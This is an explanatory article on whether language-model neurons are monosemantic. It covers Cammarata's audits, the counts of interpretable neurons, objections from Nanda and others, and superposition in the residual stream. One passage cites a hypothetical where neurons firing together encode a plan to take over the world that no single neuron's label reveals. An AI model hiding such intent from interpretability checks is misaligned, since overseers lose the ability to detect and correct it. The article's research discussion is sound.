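Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixed neurons by what he calls *recursive generalization*. During training, a neuron acquires new meanings that branch off from earlier ones. His example is a neuron that first detected "iy", then also "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the first and last meanings might think they were unrelated.

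Under superposition, meanings share a neuron because they rarely occur together, and they need not be otherwise related. "Iy" could just as easily share a neuron with Korean text. Under recursive generalization, each meaning should be linked to another, and the links should appear in order during training. Copies of the model saved early in training should contain a neuron for "iy", and that neuron should respond to "do it yourself" only in later copies.

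The two accounts also differ about the neuron's output. A neuron adds the same vector to the residual stream whichever of its meanings is present. If "diy" and "do it yourself" make similar next words more likely, the same vector can work for both. If the neuron instead combined "diy" with an unrelated topic, its output would be wrong for one of them. Other neurons would then have to cancel the error, as they did in the small networks that computed absolute values and logical formulas.

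Some neurons look more mixed than they are because the researcher can't read the input. Cammarata found a neuron in a frontier language model that fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali text and on Base64-encoded web addresses. The decoded addresses contained words with "pr", and he traced the Bengali to "pr" as well by translating it.

An auditor who looks hard enough for a common theme will probably find one, whether or not the network uses it, because a chain of associations can connect almost any two things. One possible control is to mix the strongest examples from two unrelated neurons and ask the same auditor for their one main meaning. If the auditor often found one for these artificial mixtures, a high percentage for real neurons would be much weaker evidence that each has a single meaning. Such a control is needed because even the latents of untrained transformers have received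 good automatic explanations.

Cammarata claims that superposition is so rare in neural networks that researchers can study them as if it did not occur. He still lists it as one of five possible reasons for a neuron to look polysemantic, along with recursive generalization, poor tools, poor explanations, and poor learning by the network.

### Three counts of interpretable neurons

In 2023, while at OpenAI, Cammarata started a project to explain the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an early language model. A more capable model wrote an explanation for each neuron, and the project scored the explanation by how well it predicted the neuron's activity. Even by the most generous measure, only about 1.7 percent of the neurons counted as interpretable. The 2026 figures are far higher:

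| Count | Unit | What counted as a success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Neuron | The automatic explanation scored well enough | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Neuron | Just one main meaning | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron pole | One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |

For the second count, Cammarata examined a random sample of 500 neurons with modern AI tools. That sample is large enough that chance would typically move the result by no more than about 4 percentage points either way. The uncertainty lies in judging what counts as one main meaning.

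The first two counts concern the same model but measure different things. The 2023 test required an explanation to predict when a neuron would fire and how strongly. A neuron could fail because it had several meanings, or because the explaining model described its single meaning badly. It could also fail if "V shapes" correctly described its strongest responses but poorly predicted its many weaker ones. Such a neuron would pass the 2026 count. Better tools have probably produced some real progress, but measuring it would require applying the 2023 test to new explanations of the same neurons.

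The third count also uses a different model and a different unit. Qwen3-32B, from Alibaba, is much larger and newer than GPT-2. Its neurons multiply two weighted sums, so their activity can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, whereas that of GPT-2's neurons never goes far below zero. Cammarata calls the positive and negative ends of a neuron its *poles* and counts them separately. Apart from the 90 percent with one main job, he estimates that about 7 percent of poles have two related jobs and that 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

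Counting poles gives a more favourable result than counting neurons. A neuron that was strongly positive for legal terms and strongly negative for recipes would count as two clean poles, although it responds to two unrelated things. Even if such neurons count as clean, the share of clean neurons could be lower than 90 percent. For example, if 20 of the 200 poles in a hundred neurons fail, and each belongs to a different neuron, only 80 neurons are clean at both ends.

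The shares also depend on thresholds, as Head Topics notes. Cammarata reports broadly similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. He promises details in a technical companion paper, which had not yet appeared when IBTimes UK covered the essay. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and the Qwen audit preliminary.

### Clean parts and what they do together

IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

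In his essay, Cammarata defends the loose definition. He would treat a neuron with two or three related meanings as one neuron with a group of meanings, because the grouping apparently causes the network no problems. The disagreement is partly about words, but it matters in practice. An alarm set on a neuron to detect a dangerous topic will also go off for the neuron's other meanings, even if they are naturally related.

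Nanda's other objection would apply even if every neuron represented only one feature. In the Hindustan Times, he accepts that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does, but doubts that they can guarantee a complete picture. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks, and neither neuron's label would reveal this.

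In the eight-neuron code for coloured shapes, each neuron also has one meaning, but identifying a red circle takes two neurons. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, so nobody could examine every pair, let alone every larger group. Head Topics reports a related objection, that a full explanation has to cover how neurons connect into circuits.

The essay offers a partial answer. A neuron's connections show which neurons feed into it and which ones it feeds, so each explained neuron restricts the possible explanations of its neighbours. Cammarata compares this to a crossword, where each solved word limits what the others can be. He also expects larger models to help, because their neurons are narrower and easier to recognise. On this view, mapping a whole network may be easier than searching for one vague concept such as deception, which probably consists of many finer parts. Cammarata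 agrees with Nanda that behaviour comes from combinations, and differs mainly in how tractable he expects those combinations to be. He calls it highly speculative that studying neurons directly might be most of what interpretability needs.

### Other evidence from current models

Other work on current models has found more mixing, although the methods differ. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several language-model agents to break a neuron's behaviour into simple conditions and group them by meaning. Without its refinement step, the method produced about five groups per neuron in layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B.

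One of its example neurons has a group for causation and another for the use of prepositions. Cammarata might well count this neuron as having one main function, since prepositional phrases such as "because of" and "due to" express causes. A method designed to separate meanings can therefore assign several to a neuron that an auditor looking for a common theme might count as having one.

In *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models*, Nordfors (2026) studied sets of neurons in Qwen3.8-27B, which has 64 layers of 17,408 neurons, or about 1.1 million in total. He looked for the neurons that carry an abstract pattern, such as a tipping point, separately from the topic of the text. He gave the model a passage about an ecosystem that collapses under stress and asked it to name the pattern and the subject. It answered "critical transition" and "ecosystem resilience".

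Nordfors then set the tipping-point neurons to zero throughout the model. The model still identified the subject as ecology, but it called the text nonsense and named the pattern as the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate themselves. When he silenced the ecology neurons instead, the model described a critical phenomenon but identified the subject as biophysics. Silencing the same tipping-point neurons also removed the pattern from the model's answer about a text on a deadlocked legislature, but the model still identified the subject. Silencing the same number of random neurons did not change the answers.

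Each set contained 40,000 to 53,000 neurons, and Nordfors found that very few neurons served only one pattern or topic. The set as a whole distinguishes a tipping point from other patterns. This combinatorial code is much like that of the smell receptors, and at first sight it contradicts Cammarata's 90 percent figure.

But sets this large must share some neurons, because only 21 to 27 of them would fit into 1.1 million neurons without overlap, and the model surely represents more patterns and topics than that. A neuron can also belong to several sets without having several unrelated meanings. A neuron that detected only thresholds would be useful for tipping points, physics and ecology. Nordfors's own example, neuron 13,501 in layer 22, responds mostly to tipping points and slightly to ecology, thermodynamics and collective behaviour, where tipping points are common. Cammarata could describe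 these weaker responses as offshoots.

The demonstrations cover four patterns in 14 texts, and Nordfors does not disclose how he assigned neurons to sets. The demonstrations are good evidence that the chosen sets affect the intended answers, but much weaker evidence about what each neuron means. They don't support his suggestion that such patterns are the mechanism of a language model's intelligence.

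### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Even if many neurons are polysemantic, superposition may not be the reason. Neel Nanda's glossary of interpretability terms notes that superposition in neurons implies that some are polysemantic, but polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition. Lawrence Chan's *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three ways a neuron can become polysemantic without superposition.

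The features may be at right angles to one another without lining up with the neurons. In the toy stream, for instance, the first number rose for both French and nouns, although French, noun and plural did not interfere with one another. Rotating the axes to match the features would put one feature on each axis.

A network may also represent features nonlinearly. For example, a neuron could use a value of 1 for "cat" and 2 for "car". It would then respond to both, but the two features would not have separate directions. The older networks that store a token's position in the length of a vector use this general type of code.

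Chan's third possibility is a compositional representation without features, where a network builds its representation from parts that do not correspond to a fixed list of variables. In a loosely similar way, "sun" and "sofa" both contain the letter *s*, but not because their meanings have something in common.

These causes need different remedies. A rotation would fix the first, while superposition requires a dictionary with more directions than neurons, and neither would be enough for a nonlinear code. A sparse autoencoder's success doesn't show which cause is present, because such methods can recover interpretable features even without superposition, as Barez and colleagues point out. The small logic networks also complicate the picture, because their neurons shared work even though there were twice as many as necessary.

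*Sparse probing* tests more directly how widely a feature is spread, by limiting a probe to one or a few neurons of a layer. If one neuron predicts "this is French" nearly as well as the whole layer, the feature is concentrated there. If accuracy keeps rising as the probe gets more neurons, the feature is spread over many of them. Before Cammarata's essay, researchers had used this method on full-scale language models and found clear examples of both single-meaning neurons and superposition. A successful one-neuron probe doesn't prove that the neuron has a single meaning, because the neuron can predict French reliably and still respond to other things that the researcher did not test.

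Ordinary training can produce clean neurons. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) trained multilayer perceptrons on data that fell into clusters. A substantial fraction of the neurons each specialised in one cluster, and many of these fired mostly on inputs from that cluster. This suggests that the structure of the data can determine how much neurons mix features, but it does not show whether language is clustered in this way.

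### Neuron outputs in the residual stream

Cammarata's audits concern the neurons inside MLP layers. The rest of the model receives these neurons' outputs through the residual stream, where overlap is unavoidable. In GPT-2 XL, the stream has 1,600 dimensions, so at most 1,600 vectors can be at right angles to one another. The model has 307,200 neurons, each with an output vector, or 192 per dimension. Even a single layer has 6,400 neurons, four times the number of dimensions.

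The overlap between any two outputs can be small. Two random vectors in 1,600 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±1/√1,600, or ±0.025. For 307,200 vectors, the lower bound used for the toy networks is almost the same size, so at least one pair must overlap by about that much, however training arranges them.

As with features, small overlaps add up when many neurons are active. Suppose the output vectors are random and have length 1, and every active neuron has strength 1. With 100 other neurons active, the typical error in reading one neuron is 0.25. With 5 percent of all neurons active, or 15,360, the error is about 3.1, roughly three times the signal. A neuron can therefore have a clear meaning inside its own layer and still be impossible to read back from the stream.

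Later layers may not need to recover each neuron's activation. Six neurons might write to the three-dimensional toy stream, two for each of the features French, noun and plural. The two outputs in each pair overlap completely, but the stream contains only three features, all at right angles, so the features don't interfere. If one of the neurons wrote "formal" instead, the stream would hold four features in three dimensions, and their readouts would interfere. In both cases, each neuron has one meaning and there are more neurons than dimensions.

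GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons write to a stream with 1,600 dimensions, so their output vectors overlap. Whether the stream contains superposition depends on whether later layers distinguish more than 1,600 features, and the neurons could in principle write fewer. If Cammarata is right that most neurons have their own narrow concept, fewer than 1,600 features seems unlikely. Superposition in the stream would then be more plausible, provided that later layers use those concepts separately.

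Neurons can also be clean even if the stream they take input from is crowded. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the stream and responds strongly only when the sum is high enough. Interference below this level has little effect, just as a negative bias removed the interference between neighbours in the pentagon. Neurons could therefore be where the model recovers clear variables from overlapping ones.

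Goodfire treats MLPs and the residual stream differently. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, says MLPs are already fairly sparse and tractable, but he expects the residual stream to need a tool that finds groups of dimensions. In vision models, such a tool represents a rabbit in a few dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another.

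The word "neuron" does not always refer to the same part of a network. *DUNE* (2026) uses it in Gemma 3 270M and Qwen3 0.6B for the individual outputs an MLP adds to the residual stream. The method collects texts that activate such a unit, groups them by which inputs contributed, and splits the unit's incoming weights into parts that add up to the original. At least one unit needed no split. But each unit sums contributions from the whole hidden layer, so a mixed unit would not contradict Cammarata's claim about hidden neurons.
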